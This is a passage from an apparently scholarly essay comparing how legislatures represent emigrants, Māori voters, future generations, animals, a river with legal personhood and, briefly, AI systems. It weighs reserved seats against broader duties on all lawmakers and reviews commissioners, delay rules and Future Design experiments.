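Finland shows how little a parliament with assimilated representation may say about its emigrants. Citizens abroad made up 5.6% of the electorate in 2019, and their votes counted in the districts where they or their parents had last lived. Makkonen (2021), in *Is Anyone Representing Non-resident Finnish Citizens in the Legislative Process of Finland?*, searched plenary speeches for the Finnish word for expatriate Finns and found only 83 since 1975, although members gave about 11,890 speeches a year between 2000 and 2014. The search missed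 some relevant speeches, since only 12 of the 28 in a debate on postal voting contained the word, but even several times 83 would be very few. No party mentioned expatriates in its platform.

Yet the Finnish parliament allowed dual citizenship in 2003 and voted in 2017 to let citizens abroad vote by post. Both were major reforms for emigrants, and Makkonen found that members of all the main parties took part in the debates. Emigrants can therefore gain a good deal from a parliament that rarely discusses them, but no one has the job of raising the subject between such reforms.

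### How overseas members see their job

Østergaard-Nielsen and Camatarri surveyed people who had stood for parliament in Italy's 2013 election and found that candidates abroad were more likely than those at home to see themselves as trustees, who follow their own judgement. Supporters of reserved seats usually assume that overseas members will act as delegates, who do what their voters want. The researchers had expected their result because an overseas division covers many countries and its voters want different things, which makes it hard to know what a delegate should do. They surveyed the candidates abroad in 2017, so some answers may reflect experience since the election.

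Newer work looks at who wins these seats. Gherghina and Soare (2024), in *The Political Representation and Participation of Migrants*, summarise a study of Ecuador that found candidates living abroad had an advantage in the overseas districts. A study of Italy in the same collection found that different types of politician win overseas seats and go on to different careers. Voters abroad may therefore be represented by someone who lives nearby and knows the area well, or by a party politician with better connections in the capital.

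Massimo Ungaro, a former deputy for Italians in Europe, credits overseas members with halving a property tax and getting a consulate opened in Manchester. In Yorkshire Bylines' *A compelling case for overseas constituencies*, he says that sitting on ordinary committees weakens these members' bargaining power, and that he had campaigned for special committees. Ungaro is a politician describing his own colleagues' success, but one would expect a small group to win gains like these, which are valuable to emigrants and cheap enough for a government to grant.

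### Whether campaigns look for votes abroad

American campaigns have little reason to look for voters overseas. *Overseas U.S. voters get ignored by political campaigns* (The Conversation, 2024) describes a survey of Americans in Canada by political scientists. Fewer than a third had heard from a party or candidate in 2020 or 2022, while most potential voters in the United States had. The Americans in Canada were about as interested in politics as people at home, with 55% saying they were very interested in 2020 and 44% in 2022.

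McCann and Rapoport (2023), in *Expanding the Scope of US Party Politics*, attribute the neglect partly to the electoral system. Americans abroad have no seats of their own, and many vote in states or districts that are not competitive, so a party that pays to organise in Toronto cannot be sure of winning anything. Campaigns at home also struggle to identify which people abroad can vote in a close race.

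This neglect probably lowers turnout. Van Haute and Kernalegenn cite research that found home parties' involvement to be the most important factor in emigrants' turnout. For *The Long Reach of US Party Politics* (2026), McCann, Klekowski von Koppenfels and Rapoport surveyed members of Democrats Abroad, the Democratic Party's overseas branch, twice during the 2024 campaign. Those who had heard from Democratic campaigns were more likely to donate, persuade others or send postcards. This does not prove that contact made them active, since campaigns find active people more easily, and the 1,145 people who answered both surveys were already party members, with an average age of 66.

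No member of Congress represents only Americans abroad, but the Democratic Party gives them something close to reserved seats. Democrats Abroad, which the party has treated as a state committee since 1976, now has branches in almost 60 countries. It holds its own presidential primary for members who do not vote in a state primary, and in 2024 it had more convention delegates than Alaska or Wyoming. The Republican National Committee has voted several times against creating an equivalent.

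### Italian citizenship and American taxes

On 28 March 2025 the Italian government restricted citizenship by descent through an emergency decree, which parliament turned into Law 74 in May. Until then, descendants of an Italian emigrant could often claim citizenship no matter how many generations had passed. Now a person born abroad with another nationality generally qualifies only if a parent or grandparent held only Italian citizenship, or if a parent who was already a citizen lived in Italy for two years before the birth. Applications made before the decree still fall under the old rules.

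The Senate passed the law by 81 votes to 37 and the Chamber by 137 to 83. The Democratic Party, which had won seven of the 12 overseas seats, opposed it. The overseas members could not have stopped it even by acting together. Even if all eight overseas deputies had voted for the law, switching their votes would have cut the majority in the Chamber only from 54 to 38.

Parliament changed the decree before approving it. The original version accepted anyone with a parent or grandparent born in Italy. The final version excludes, for example, someone whose Italian-born grandfather later also became an Argentine citizen. Parliament also allowed many people born in Italy who had lost their citizenship by naturalising elsewhere to recover it by the end of 2027. Overseas members and emigrants' associations had wanted such a measure for years, so emigrants gained something from a law that mostly went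 against them.

It is not obvious what a good overseas member should have done. Most of the people whose claims the law ended were not yet recognised as citizens, so they had never been able to vote for one. Italians already on the registry kept their citizenship. Many can no longer pass it on automatically to children born abroad, but they may get faster service from consulates with fewer applications to process.

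The American test concerns the tax on income that citizens earn abroad, an old rule that Congress has kept and almost no other country has. Many Americans abroad owe nothing because they can exclude up to $130,000 of foreign earnings (for 2025) and claim credit for foreign taxes, but they still have to file returns. In 2007 Representatives Carolyn Maloney, a New York Democrat, and Joe Wilson, a South Carolina Republican, founded the Americans Abroad Caucus to take up such problems. A caucus is a voluntary group of members and cannot send a bill to the floor.

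Two Republicans, George Holding of North Carolina in 2018 and Darin LaHood of Illinois in December 2024, introduced bills to tax Americans abroad mainly on their American income. Both bills lapsed within weeks, when the session of Congress ended. Donald Trump promised during the 2024 campaign to end double taxation of Americans abroad, but the large tax law of July 2025 did not change the rule that taxes them on their worldwide income. Members and candidates therefore take up the cause without reserved seats, but none of them risks much by dropping it. A member elected by overseas voters would have to explain that decision to constituents who file American tax returns every year.

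These two cases cannot show how much difference the design makes, because they also differ in other ways. Stopping a government's bill is a different task from persuading Congress to repeal a tax rule. Italians abroad make up about 9% of Italian citizens, while Americans abroad make up about 1% of Americans. Italian governments can usually count on a disciplined majority, which American presidents often lack. A country whose politicians already care about its emigrants is also more likely to give them seats, and might have passed the same laws for them without those seats.

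### The Māori seats in New Zealand

New Zealand is a closer comparison because its parliament represents Māori, the country's indigenous people, in both ways. Māori have had separate seats since 1867. Since 1975, every voter of Māori descent has been able to choose between the Māori roll, which elects the members for those seats, and the general roll, which elects the other local members.

In 1986 the Royal Commission on the Electoral System recommended abolishing the Māori seats if New Zealand adopted proportional representation. *Towards a Better Democracy*, its report, argued that separate seats had let other members neglect Māori concerns because those members did not need votes from the Māori roll. There were only four Māori seats, and Labour had won all of them at every general election since 1943, so neither main party had much reason to compete for them. Under proportional representation,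 a Māori vote anywhere in the country would help a party win seats. The Commission also proposed exempting parties that mainly represented Māori from the minimum share of the vote that other parties would need.

Many Māori opposed abolition because they saw the seats as their one guaranteed voice in parliament and as recognition of their standing under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. When parliament adopted the new voting system in 1993, it kept the seats and did not include the exemption.

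The Commission was right about the effect of proportional representation. Parties began to compete for Māori votes and nominate more Māori candidates, and most Māori members of parliament now hold general or party-list seats. But the separate seats also mattered. In 2004 Labour held all seven Māori seats, and its government passed a law that took away the right of Māori to ask the courts to recognise customary ownership of the foreshore and seabed. One Labour member, Tariana Turia, resigned over the law, won her seat back in a by-election and helped to found the Māori Party, which took four of the seven seats from Labour in 2005.

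After the 2008 election the Māori Party supported a National government, and in 2011 parliament replaced the 2004 law with one that let Māori go to court again. Many Māori thought the new law did not go far enough. Still, voters on the Māori roll had punished the party that held their seats, and the new members they elected used their position to get the law changed. This required a group with its own electorate, a party willing to compete for it, and a government that wanted the extra votes. Italy's overseas senators had a similar opportunity in 2006, but they rarely have one.

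The Māori seats also give a small party a way into parliament. In 2023 Te Pāti Māori (the Māori Party) won about 3% of the party vote, below the 5% threshold. Parties that win a local seat are exempt from the threshold, and the party won six of the seven Māori seats.

The number of Māori seats depends on which roll Māori choose. Officials first calculate the number of people per general seat in the South Island, which always has 16 general seats. They then multiply the population of Māori descent, including children, by the share of Māori voters on the Māori roll, and divide the result by the South Island figure. Since 2023 Māori have been able to change rolls at almost any time except in the three months before a general election. If many move to the general roll, the next calculation gives fewer Māori seats, so the votes of those who stay do not carry more weight. The 2022 Italian bill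 that would have given emigrants a similar choice had no such adjustment.

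## Seats and other devices for future people

Someone who will be born in 2100 cannot vote today, so people alive now would have to choose a proxy to fill any seat for future people. Future people also could not vote against a proxy who ignored them, whereas Italians abroad can vote against a deputy who does, and in 2005 voters on the Māori roll turned against the party that had passed the foreshore law.

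The philosophers Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren called for political representation of future people in 1983. They complained that democracies had no institution for it and that elected members naturally look after the citizens who can vote them out. Governments have since created quite a few such institutions. In *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, Rose (2024) searched the 84 countries and territories that the research group Freedom House rates as free. He found 25 public bodies, some now defunct, whose job is or was to represent future people's interests to a government or parliament, with regular access to it. They are independent guardians, advisory bodies or councils of interest groups. Reserved seats with a vote in the legislature seem to exist only as proposals.

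### Who chooses the proxy, and who can dismiss one

Whoever designs such a post has to decide who selects the proxy, what counts as evidence of future people's interests, and who can remove a proxy who does badly.

Anyone who might select a representative for future people has interests in the present. Israel tried to limit the influence of those interests when its parliament, the Knesset, created a Commissioner for Future Generations in 2001. Candidates needed a relevant degree and five years' work in the field, and could not have been politically active for the previous two years. *Constitutional Experiments* (Ekeli 2009) reports that a committee of three members of parliament and three academics nominated at least two people, and the Speaker of the Knesset chose one. Rose adds that each nominee needed four of the six votes, so neither the politicians nor the academics could nominate anyone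 alone, although the Speaker, a politician, still made the final choice.

None of this meant that future people had authorised the commissioner. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld argues that a person can represent a group without its authorisation if the relevant audience accepts that person as the group's representative. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey apply this idea to courts in *Enfranchising the future*. In 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines let a group of children, acting through their parents, sue on behalf of later generations to stop the government issuing logging licences. An audience's acceptance explains how a proxy gets a hearing, but it does not show that the proxy has understood the people concerned.

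A proxy for future people never hears from them and must infer their needs, and the inference gets weaker the further ahead it reaches. Some philosophers reply that certain interests are safe to assume, such as food, health, basic rights and the freedom to run one's own life. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey point out that the last of these is a problem because respecting people's freedom usually means following their preferences, which nobody knows yet.

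Dismissal is an even harder problem. If the government can dismiss the proxy it appoints, the proxy has a reason not to offend it. If nobody can, a proxy who does the job badly or passes off personal opinions as the wishes of future people stays in place. Most proposals for seats are attempts to find someone other than the government who could dismiss the proxy.

### Reserved seats and a second chamber

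Andrew Dobson, a British political theorist, proposed in 1996 that environmentalists should vote on behalf of future people. Members of environmental organisations would form a separate electorate, choose candidates from among themselves and elect them to reserved seats. The winners could introduce bills and vote like any other member. According to Ekeli (2016), in *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations*, Dobson relied on environmentalists to care about later generations and know something about the threats to them. A member who neglected the future would lose the seat at the next election.

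Dobson's plan gives environmentalists two votes and everyone else one. Since most environmentalists probably favour the same few parties, the plan would also give those parties extra seats. Dobson answers that environmentalists could give up their ordinary vote. Everyone would then have one vote, but the votes could still carry different weight. If 2% of voters joined the separate electorate and it filled 5% of the seats, each of their votes would weigh about 2.6 times as much as anyone else's. New Zealand avoids this by adjusting the number of Māori seats to the number of people on the Māori roll. If Dobson's seats worked the same way, future people's share of parliament would rise and fall with the membership of environmental groups.

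Ekeli also objects that environmentalists are not the only people who care about future people, and that public debt and pensions affect future people too. Informed people disagree about what would serve them best. Somebody would have to decide which organisations qualify, and every party would have a stake in the decision.

Kristian Skagen Ekeli, a Norwegian philosopher, tried to repair these faults in 2005. In his version, every voter gets a second vote to help fill about 5% of the seats, and anyone concerned for posterity can found a party to contest them. Everyone has the same number of votes, and parties can offer competing views of what future people need. But the seats exist because present voters are thought short-sighted, and the same voters would fill them. Ekeli regards this as perhaps the most serious problem with the plan.

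Five percent of a 400-member chamber is 20 members. By the same rough calculation as for Italy's six overseas senators, they would decide about 20 of every 100 votes in the chamber if they voted together. If people used their second vote much like their first and the 20 members split 12 to 8, they would decide only about four. Almost all the value of the seats therefore depends on people voting differently when they are asked on the ballot paper to think of the future.

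The German political scientist Tine Stein proposes that parliament, rather than voters, elect an ecological council whose members serve a single nine-year term and can delay laws. Since they can't be re-elected, they don't need to court popularity. Ekeli replies that the parties would fill the council with their own supporters, and would try harder to do so the more power it had.

John and MacAskill go furthest in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, proposing an upper house that would act only for future generations. Every bill would have to pass both houses. Members of the upper house would be chosen by lot, most from ordinary citizens and some from experts, which would free them from parties and donors. The house would work with an independent research body to set itself measurable long-term targets, and members would have to justify their bills by those targets.

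John and MacAskill propose pensions that depend on results as a substitute for dismissal. Decades after members leave, officials would set their pensions according to how far the country had met the targets. Alternatively, the members sitting at that time would decide, knowing that later members would judge them in turn. Members could not be too old when they started, because they would need to live long enough to receive the pension.

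This is the most inventive answer to the accountability problem, but its incentives extend only so far into the future. A 35-year-old member may care about a pension set 40 years later, but a decision that does its damage after 200 years will not reduce that pension unless every house in the chain correctly guesses what the next one will think. A later house might also reward its predecessors for favouring its own generation at the expense of later ones. John and MacAskill call the design speculative and say it needs a more long-term political culture than any modern country has. A country with such a culture would presumably have a less short-sighted ordinary parliament too.

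### Letting a minority of members delay a law

By 2009 Ekeli had moved from proposing reserved seats to proposing a rule that would let any third of the existing legislature delay legislation.

1. At least a third of the members object that a bill could seriously harm future people, and they present initial evidence.
2. They can demand that parliament wait until after the next election before passing it, or that voters decide the matter in a referendum one to two years later.
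3. Members who want to go ahead, perhaps a tenth of the chamber, can appeal to a constitutional court. They then have to rebut the evidence of harm.
4. The court can cancel the delay if the evidence is unconvincing or if it suspects a tactical motive.
5. An ordinary majority, in parliament or in the referendum, makes the final decision.

Every member who uses this power was elected in the normal way, and no group of citizens gets an extra vote. The power is also much stronger than a handful of seats for future people. Twenty such members in a chamber of 400 can lose every vote, whereas 134 ordinary members could delay a bill for years. The threat of delay alone might persuade a government to change a bill beforehand.

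In most parliaments, though, the third that objects would be the opposition. Ekeli expects the need for evidence, the court and the fear of losing votes to discourage abuse. That seems optimistic, because almost any large tax or spending bill has long-term effects that an economist could describe as harmful. The device also works only against new laws. An opposition could delay a carbon tax by arguing that slower growth will leave later generations poorer, but nobody could use the rule against a government that did nothing about emissions. A right to delay could make matters worse where the main danger comes from failing to legislate.

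### Changing what present voters and members consider

Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, proposed in 2010 that present citizens act as trustees of the democratic process. They would represent future citizens by leaving them a democracy that still lets them make their own decisions. This requires much less foresight than speaking for future citizens' preferences, and it avoids deciding for them. It is less useful for choices such as how much public debt to leave, which can harm future people without damaging their democracy.

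Another old proposal, often called Demeny voting after the demographer Paul Demeny, would give parents extra votes to cast for their children. These children already exist and their parents know them, but the extra votes would do nothing directly for people born later. Parents also have present interests of their own, such as child benefits. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey note that the living young may prefer adapting to climate change, which helps them soon, over cutting emissions, which mostly helps people after them. Saijo (2025) reports in *Future design* that laboratory experiments have failed to show that Demeny voting works.

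Impact statements change the information legislators have without changing how voting works. A bill that Lord Bird introduced in Britain's House of Lords would have required public bodies to assess how their proposals would affect people at least 25 years ahead, or explain why they need not. It did not become law. John and MacAskill want such statements for all legislation with significant long-term effects. Under their proposal, the penalty when a statement predicts harm could range from embarrassment to an insurance premium that legislators pay against the expected damage.

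Much then depends on how the statement counts distant harm. An office that discounts losses by 3% a year merely because they come later would record a €1 million loss a century from now as about €52,000. John and MacAskill would forbid this kind of discounting. Officials could still give less weight to uncertain effects, and nearly all effects over a century are uncertain, so a government could often reach the answer it wanted without breaking the rule.

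John and MacAskill also propose permanent assemblies of 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lot to serve for about two years, to advise on long-term questions. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly shows that such bodies can influence law, since its deliberations led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion. However, living people had strong views on abortion and could vote on it. John, in *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?*, would instead recruit assemblies from the young and hold them to account in retrospect.

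### Speaking as a future resident

In Future Design, some of the people making a decision are asked to speak as if they lived in the future. Tatsuyoshi Saijo and other researchers in Japan began to develop it in the early 2010s. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues tested the idea in 2014 on students at Kochi University of Technology and reported the results in *Negotiating with the future* (2016).

Groups of three students played successive generations. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two amounts to share, which started at 3,600 yen (option A) and 2,700 yen (option B). Choosing A reduced both amounts by 900 yen for the next group, and choosing B left them unchanged. If every group chose A, the first would share 3,600 yen, the second 2,700 and the third 1,800. Groups could see what earlier groups had chosen but could not reward or punish them.

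The experiment had 12 chains of five groups. In seven chains, the researchers told one member of each group to negotiate on behalf of the groups still to come, although that member's pay still depended on the group's choice. Of these 35 groups, 21 (60%) chose option B, compared with seven of the 25 groups (28%) without such a member.

The speakers persuaded others. Among their fellow group members, 54% ended up favouring B, compared with 28% of students in groups without a speaker. The effect was largest in groups where a test had shown that at least one of the three students was not especially generous. None of the nine such groups without a speaker chose B, while 13 of the 21 with a speaker did. But ten of the 33 speakers who stated a final view in the ten-minute game favoured A, siding with the present against the interests they had been told to defend.

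Kamijo and colleagues calculate that a difference as large as 60% versus 28% is unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.019). Their test treats the 60 decisions as separate, but groups in the same chain saw one another's choices, so comparing the 12 chains is safer. The chains without speakers made 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 sustainable choices, and those with speakers made 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. Randomly shuffling these totals between the two conditions produces a gap at least this large about one time in 20. The effect is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the published *p*-value implies. The researchers also warn that Japanese students may have been trying to please their professors.

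Later versions of the game, which Saijo reviews, had mixed results.

| Place | What the researchers added | Sustainable choices without it | Sustainable choices with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochi, Japan | One member speaks for later groups | 28% | 60% |
| Dhaka, Bangladesh | One member speaks for later groups | about 30% | about 30% |
| Bangladesh, revised game | All members first choose as the next generation, then as themselves | about 30% | over 80% |
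| Nepal | Later groups learn the reasons for each decision | 64% | 85% |

In Dhaka, having one person speak for future generations had no effect, but asking everyone to imagine themselves in those generations' place had a large effect. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) tested a similar exercise on people deciding alone in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, and it again made sustainable choices more likely.

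Studies outside these games ask about real policies, but the choices usually cost participants nothing. For *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 950 people online in Taiwan and asked half of them to imagine themselves as a future generation. This raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax over the existing subsidy scheme by 11%. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) sent some of 1,654 American parents an AI-generated letter from a person in the future, in some cases supposedly their own child. The letters made parents more concerned for future generations, but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their donations. Reading an appeal from a future person may influence people less than having to argue for future people's interests themselves.

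The best-known field trial took place in 2015 in Yahaba, a town in northern Japan that had to write a plan for 2060. Some residents discussed the plan as themselves, while others put on festival coats and spoke as residents of 2060. The first group talked about present shortages, such as places in nursing homes. The second proposed larger changes, including a nature park on a local mountain. In a later session on the water supply, the same residents proposed raising their own water charges, and the town then did so. This account comes from Saijo, who invented the method, and a town willing to try it may have been unusually open to such ideas.

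People who speak for imagined future generations may also just repeat present wishes. *Rethinking Future Generations* makes this criticism of Future Design and of earlier exercises in which students played people of the future. The experiments cannot rule this out, because the researchers had already decided that the next generation wanted more money. The results show that people can become more willing to make a sacrifice, but give little evidence of whether they can work out which sacrifice would help.

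The trials are relevant to the choice between separate and mixed representation. Saijo reports that when one group speaks for the present and another for the future, they often reach deadlock, while people who take each viewpoint in turn tend to reconcile the two. The lone speaker's failure in Dhaka fits that pattern. Both are reasons to doubt that a few reserved seats would change how the other members vote.

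### What became of the real institutions

Israel's commissioner could examine bills, speak in Knesset committees, initiate bills and demand information from government agencies. The first commissioner's term ended in 2006, and the Knesset never filled the post again. France's Council for the Rights of Future Generations also continued to exist legally after it had stopped operating. So a government can get rid of a proxy without repealing anything. Italy could not leave its overseas seats empty in this way, because the constitution fixes their number and voters fill them.

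Hungary's parliament elected its first commissioner for future generations in 2008. The commissioner could investigate complaints, comment on bills and take part in court cases over the environment. When a new constitution took effect in 2012, the office became a deputy's post under a single commissioner for fundamental rights. Hungary still has an ombudsman for future generations, but the post is less independent than it was.

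John and MacAskill conclude from Israel and Hungary that institutions with a veto or similarly decisive powers are too partisan to survive a change of government. The Israeli case does not fit well, because none of the main powers Ekeli lists is a veto. It suggests, more discouragingly, that even a mainly advisory office can annoy legislators enough for them to drop it.

Finland's Committee for the Future was set up in 1993 and became permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are ordinary members of parliament from all the main parties. They respond to a report on the future that each government must produce, and they study technology and long-term trends, but they rarely handle bills. The committee doesn't threaten any party's majority, which may explain both why it has lasted and why it is hard to name a law it changed. Its design is the closest of these bodies to assimilated representation, since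 its members answer to the same voters as other members of parliament.

Wales has gone further with a 2015 act that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their actions. The act also created a Future Generations Commissioner, whom Welsh ministers appoint. The commissioner can review a public body and make recommendations, which the body must follow unless it has good reason not to or finds another way. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and in 2019 the Welsh government cancelled it, citing its cost and environmental harm. She had no power to stop the road, and ministers might have dropped it anyway, but they had to make the decision knowing that the official responsible for future generations opposed it.

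These four cases fit Rose's finding that most of the 25 bodies can voice future people's interests, but many can do little when a government ignores them. Rose expects a stronger legal basis to make a body more resilient. That is plausible, though Hungary shows that a government with enough votes can rewrite even the constitution.

International bodies have moved more slowly. Campaigners proposed a UN High Commissioner for Future Generations for the Rio+20 conference in 2012, but governments did not create one. In September 2024, governments adopted a Declaration on Future Generations at the UN's Summit of the Future. It is not legally binding, and they are not due to formally review what they have done about it until the General Assembly session that opens in September 2028. The Secretary-General has proposed a special envoy for future generations, and the president of the European Commission,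 Ursula von der Leyen, has appointed a commissioner for intergenerational fairness, as Philosophy News notes.

### Disagreement among future people, and policies that change who is born

Future people will not all want the same things. People living in 2050 might prefer cheap energy, even if it leaves a larger clean-up to people living in 2150. Emigrants disagree too, but they can vote for different candidates. A proxy for future people has to settle such conflicts alone, and the losers will never be able to object. Ekeli's competing parties for the future would at least argue the matter in public, though present voters would still choose among them. The safest course is to confine a proxy to interests that people in 2050 and 2150 almost certainly share, such as a habitable climate and working institutions. Most of a legislature's work falls outside those interests, so an official who can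 intervene on certain bills would suit the role better than a member who votes on all of them.

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a stranger difficulty. A large change in energy policy alters where people live and work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century or two it may have led to an entirely different set of people. Someone born in 2200 into a damaged climate could then hardly complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. If nobody is worse off, it is unclear whose interest the proxy is defending.

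Partridge, in *The Future*, replies that we can deal with future generations only as a class, whose members we know by general human characteristics and not as individuals. Legislatures already work this way. A member for Buffalo who votes for a flood barrier acts for whoever will live by the river in 30 years, including people who have not yet moved there. The reply works well when roughly the same number of people will live under either policy. It leaves open how a proxy should vote on a policy that would lead to many more people or far fewer, because the size of the class then depends on which policy is chosen.

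A more practical objection is that future people may need no representative at all. *Future generations in democracy* argues that genuine representation violates political equality and can distort debate, and that its supporters overlook how existing institutions could take future interests into account. This is persuasive against voting seats, because such a seat gives somebody alive today an extra share of power, and future people can never correct how that person uses it. The argument is weaker against an office that can investigate, publish and demand an answer but cannot vote. Members of parliament can consider future people without being told to, but Finland's members hardly ever mentioned even citizens abroad, who, unlike future people, can vote and write letters.

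## Representing animals and AI systems

Animals, like future people, cannot vote for a representative or remove one. But unlike people who will be born in 2100, they are alive now, so a proxy for dairy cows can visit a farm, and researchers can observe what animals choose, avoid and fear. AI systems present a different difficulty, because nobody knows whether they want anything, even when they write fluently about what they want.

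### Dedicated representatives for animals

Most states have animal welfare laws because they accept that some animals are sentient, meaning that they can experience the world. Alasdair Cochrane, a British political theorist, argues in *Sentientist Politics* (2018) that these laws do too little, because they have allowed industrial farming. Cochrane wants legislatures to include members whose only job is to represent animals. An outline of the book, from the same symposium as Milburn's *Sentientist politics gone wild* (2020), gives three reasons why members who also represent people would neglect animals: political systems have always excluded animals, animals cannot take part in making policy, and nobody can hold a legislator accountable to them.

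Since animals cannot hold their representatives to account, Cochrane would have people do it through regular elections. The voters might meet in citizens' assemblies, where they would question the candidates and examine their records before choosing the best trustee. The representatives would train in listening and spend time with the animals they speak for. An assembly that has heard evidence should choose better than an ordinary electorate. In most countries, however, most of its members would eat meat, and a candidate who promised to end industrial farming would be proposing to make their food more expensive.

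Cochrane's representatives would also speak for wild animals. Kimberly Smith, an American political scientist, had proposed representing only domesticated animals, because only they live with people in relationships of care and dependence. Cochrane replies that decisions about fishing, fossil fuels and land deeply affect wild animals, and that people depend on them to pollinate crops. This argument is close to the all-affected principle and is just as hard to limit.

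A member who represents both foxes and rabbits would also have to choose between them. Cochrane argues that the member should weigh their interests impartially and intervene in nature only where help is likely to be effective and proportionate. Removing predators would usually fail that test, because prey populations would surge and other species would suffer.

A legislature could not set the number of animal seats by counting animals. New Zealand has more than four sheep for every person, so apportioning seats by population would give sheep at least 80% of its parliament. Farmers could also increase the number of animal seats by breeding more animals.

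### Animals as members of the community

In *Zoopolis* (2011), the Canadian philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that domesticated animals are members of human communities and should therefore be citizens, with rights to representation and participation. These animals already live among people under human government, and people made them dependent by breeding them. *Citizenship* (2014), a post on a law blog, quotes their summary. If residence is the test, domesticated animals in Italy have a stronger claim to representation in the Italian parliament than Italians living abroad.

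Donaldson and Kymlicka treat other animals differently in *Political Animals*. Wild animals that live far from people would govern themselves on their own territory, and states would deal with them through something like diplomacy. Rats, crows and raccoons, which live among people without belonging to their society, would be "denizens", with a right to live there but no citizenship.

Donaldson and Kymlicka point to research suggesting that many animals have a politics of their own. In one group of olive baboons, tuberculosis killed the dominant males. The survivors became more tolerant and cooperative, newcomers learned the same habits, and the change outlasted every baboon that had lived through the epidemic. This is good evidence that animals can pass on ways of living together, but not that they can debate legislation. Donaldson and Kymlicka do not claim that they can, and focus on small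 settings such as sanctuaries for former farm animals, where people watch how the animals use the land and respond by building, for example, a larger pond or more heat shelters.

Bauböck, in *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?*, accepts that such a sanctuary can be a political community. But national parliaments would still set its powers by law, and animals cannot hold office or deliberate in those parliaments. Bauböck concludes that animals can hardly become equal citizens of democratic states. This argument is persuasive against equal citizenship, but it does not rule out giving animals a proxy. Small children cannot hold office either, and they are citizens whose interests parliaments must consider.

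### A duty on everyone who makes policy

Another approach obliges existing policymakers to consider animals, without adding seats. The European Union's treaties require the Union and its members to pay full regard to animal welfare in areas such as farming, fisheries and transport. A British law of 2022 created an Animal Sentience Committee, which can report on whether ministers have properly considered a policy's effects on animals. The responsible minister must reply to Parliament within three months.

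A general duty is attractive mainly because it stops legislators from leaving the subject to a few specialists, as other French senators seem to have done with emigrants. Bauböck adds that only majority support among human voters can improve animals' lives. Cochrane objects that industrial farming has continued even though states have had welfare duties for decades. Both are right, and Bauböck's point also limits what Cochrane's representatives could do, since a handful of members would lose most votes on farming. They would probably achieve more by investigating farms and forcing ministers to answer, and a body like the British committee can do some of that without a seat in the legislature.

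People can also elect animal advocates through the ordinary system. The Dutch Party for the Animals entered parliament in 2006. *Party Politics for Animal Advocacy* finds that such parties have won national or regional seats in five countries and brought animals moderate benefits, along with a few very large ones when the balance of seats gave a small party the chance to secure them. The Dutch system helps because a party needs only 1/150 of the national vote to win a seat. If the same supporters were spread across single-member districts, they would probably elect nobody.

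### The two guardians of the Whanganui River

New Zealand already uses proxies for a non-human. Its *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* made the Whanganui River a legal person, named Te Awa Tupua, and created a two-person office to act for it. The iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate one guardian, and the environment minister nominates the other for the Crown. The two sides jointly appoint both guardians for three years.

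One of the first pair was Tariana Turia, who had earlier resigned from Labour over the foreshore law. The other was the educator Turama Hawira, according to Waatea News' *Turia appointed human face of Whanganui River* (2017). RNZ's *Crown and iwi appoint new ‘face and voice’ of Whanganui River* reports that Keria Ponga replaced Turia in 2021.

The guardians' strongest powers are over land and money. The act transferred the Crown's parts of the riverbed to the river, and the guardians act as its landowner, except where conservation authorities keep that role. They can grant leases shorter than 35 years and agree to take over more of the bed from private owners. People may need their consent to use the bed. The guardians also run a NZ$30 million fund for projects that benefit the river, and can take part in official proceedings that affect it.

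The guardians have much less control over the water. The river does not own its water or its fish, and a company can take, dam or discharge into the water without the guardians' consent. Officials may treat the guardians as an affected party when the company applies for a permit. Existing permits, private property rights and public access continue. Officials whose decisions affect the river must take its legal status into account and explain in writing how they did so, but they keep their discretion. A separate group of up to 17 members, including councils, iwi and the electricity company Genesis Energy, writes the strategy for the river. Neither the current guardians nor their successors can sell or mortgage the riverbed.

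The rules on dismissal are unusually good for a proxy. Removing either guardian requires the agreement of both the government and the iwi. Since an amendment in 2022, a guardian whose term runs out stays in office until reappointed or replaced. A government therefore cannot empty the post by making no appointment, as happened with Israel's commissioner for future generations.

The New Zealand arrangement depends on the iwi, who regard the river's health as inseparable from their own and whose historical claims the act settled. They know the river and have reason to complain if a guardian neglects it. Farm animals have no such community to speak for them, because the people who know them best are usually farmers who profit from them. AI systems are in a similar position with their developers. A legislature that copied the New Zealand model would need a second nominator independent of both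 the government and the owner.

### What it takes to belong to a democratic people

The political theorists Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg asked in 2022 what would entitle an AI system to membership of a democratic people. They argue that laws must affect the system or apply to it, and that it must also be both a "patient", with interests that matter politically for its own sake, and an "agent", capable of political action or judgement.

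The all-affected principle shows why the first condition is necessary. Rules on AI affect AI systems, and those systems pursue goals only in the thin sense that plants and viruses do. If having goals were enough, viruses would qualify for membership. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg consider counting only beings that can form and pursue plans for their own lives, but that would exclude the interests of small children. They find consciousness a more plausible threshold.

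Dahl's rule, which includes everyone subject to the laws, leads to the second condition. On one reading, any legal person is subject to the law. A parliament could then add members to the people by statute, and the Whanganui River might already be a member. On a stricter reading, a member must be able to follow the law and recognise its authority as legitimate, which requires moral judgement.

Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg thought that AI systems might learn to follow the law but doubted whether they would ever meet the last requirement, moral judgement. Language models have since become much better at interpreting legal texts. The doubt about moral judgement is harder to settle, because a model can write a good argument that a government is legitimate without anyone knowing whether the model accepts the conclusion.

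If membership requires both consciousness and political judgement, an AI system with only consciousness would be in the same position as a cow. Its interests would deserve consideration, and a proxy might speak for it, but it would have no vote. A system that felt nothing would have no interests to represent, even if it argued brilliantly.

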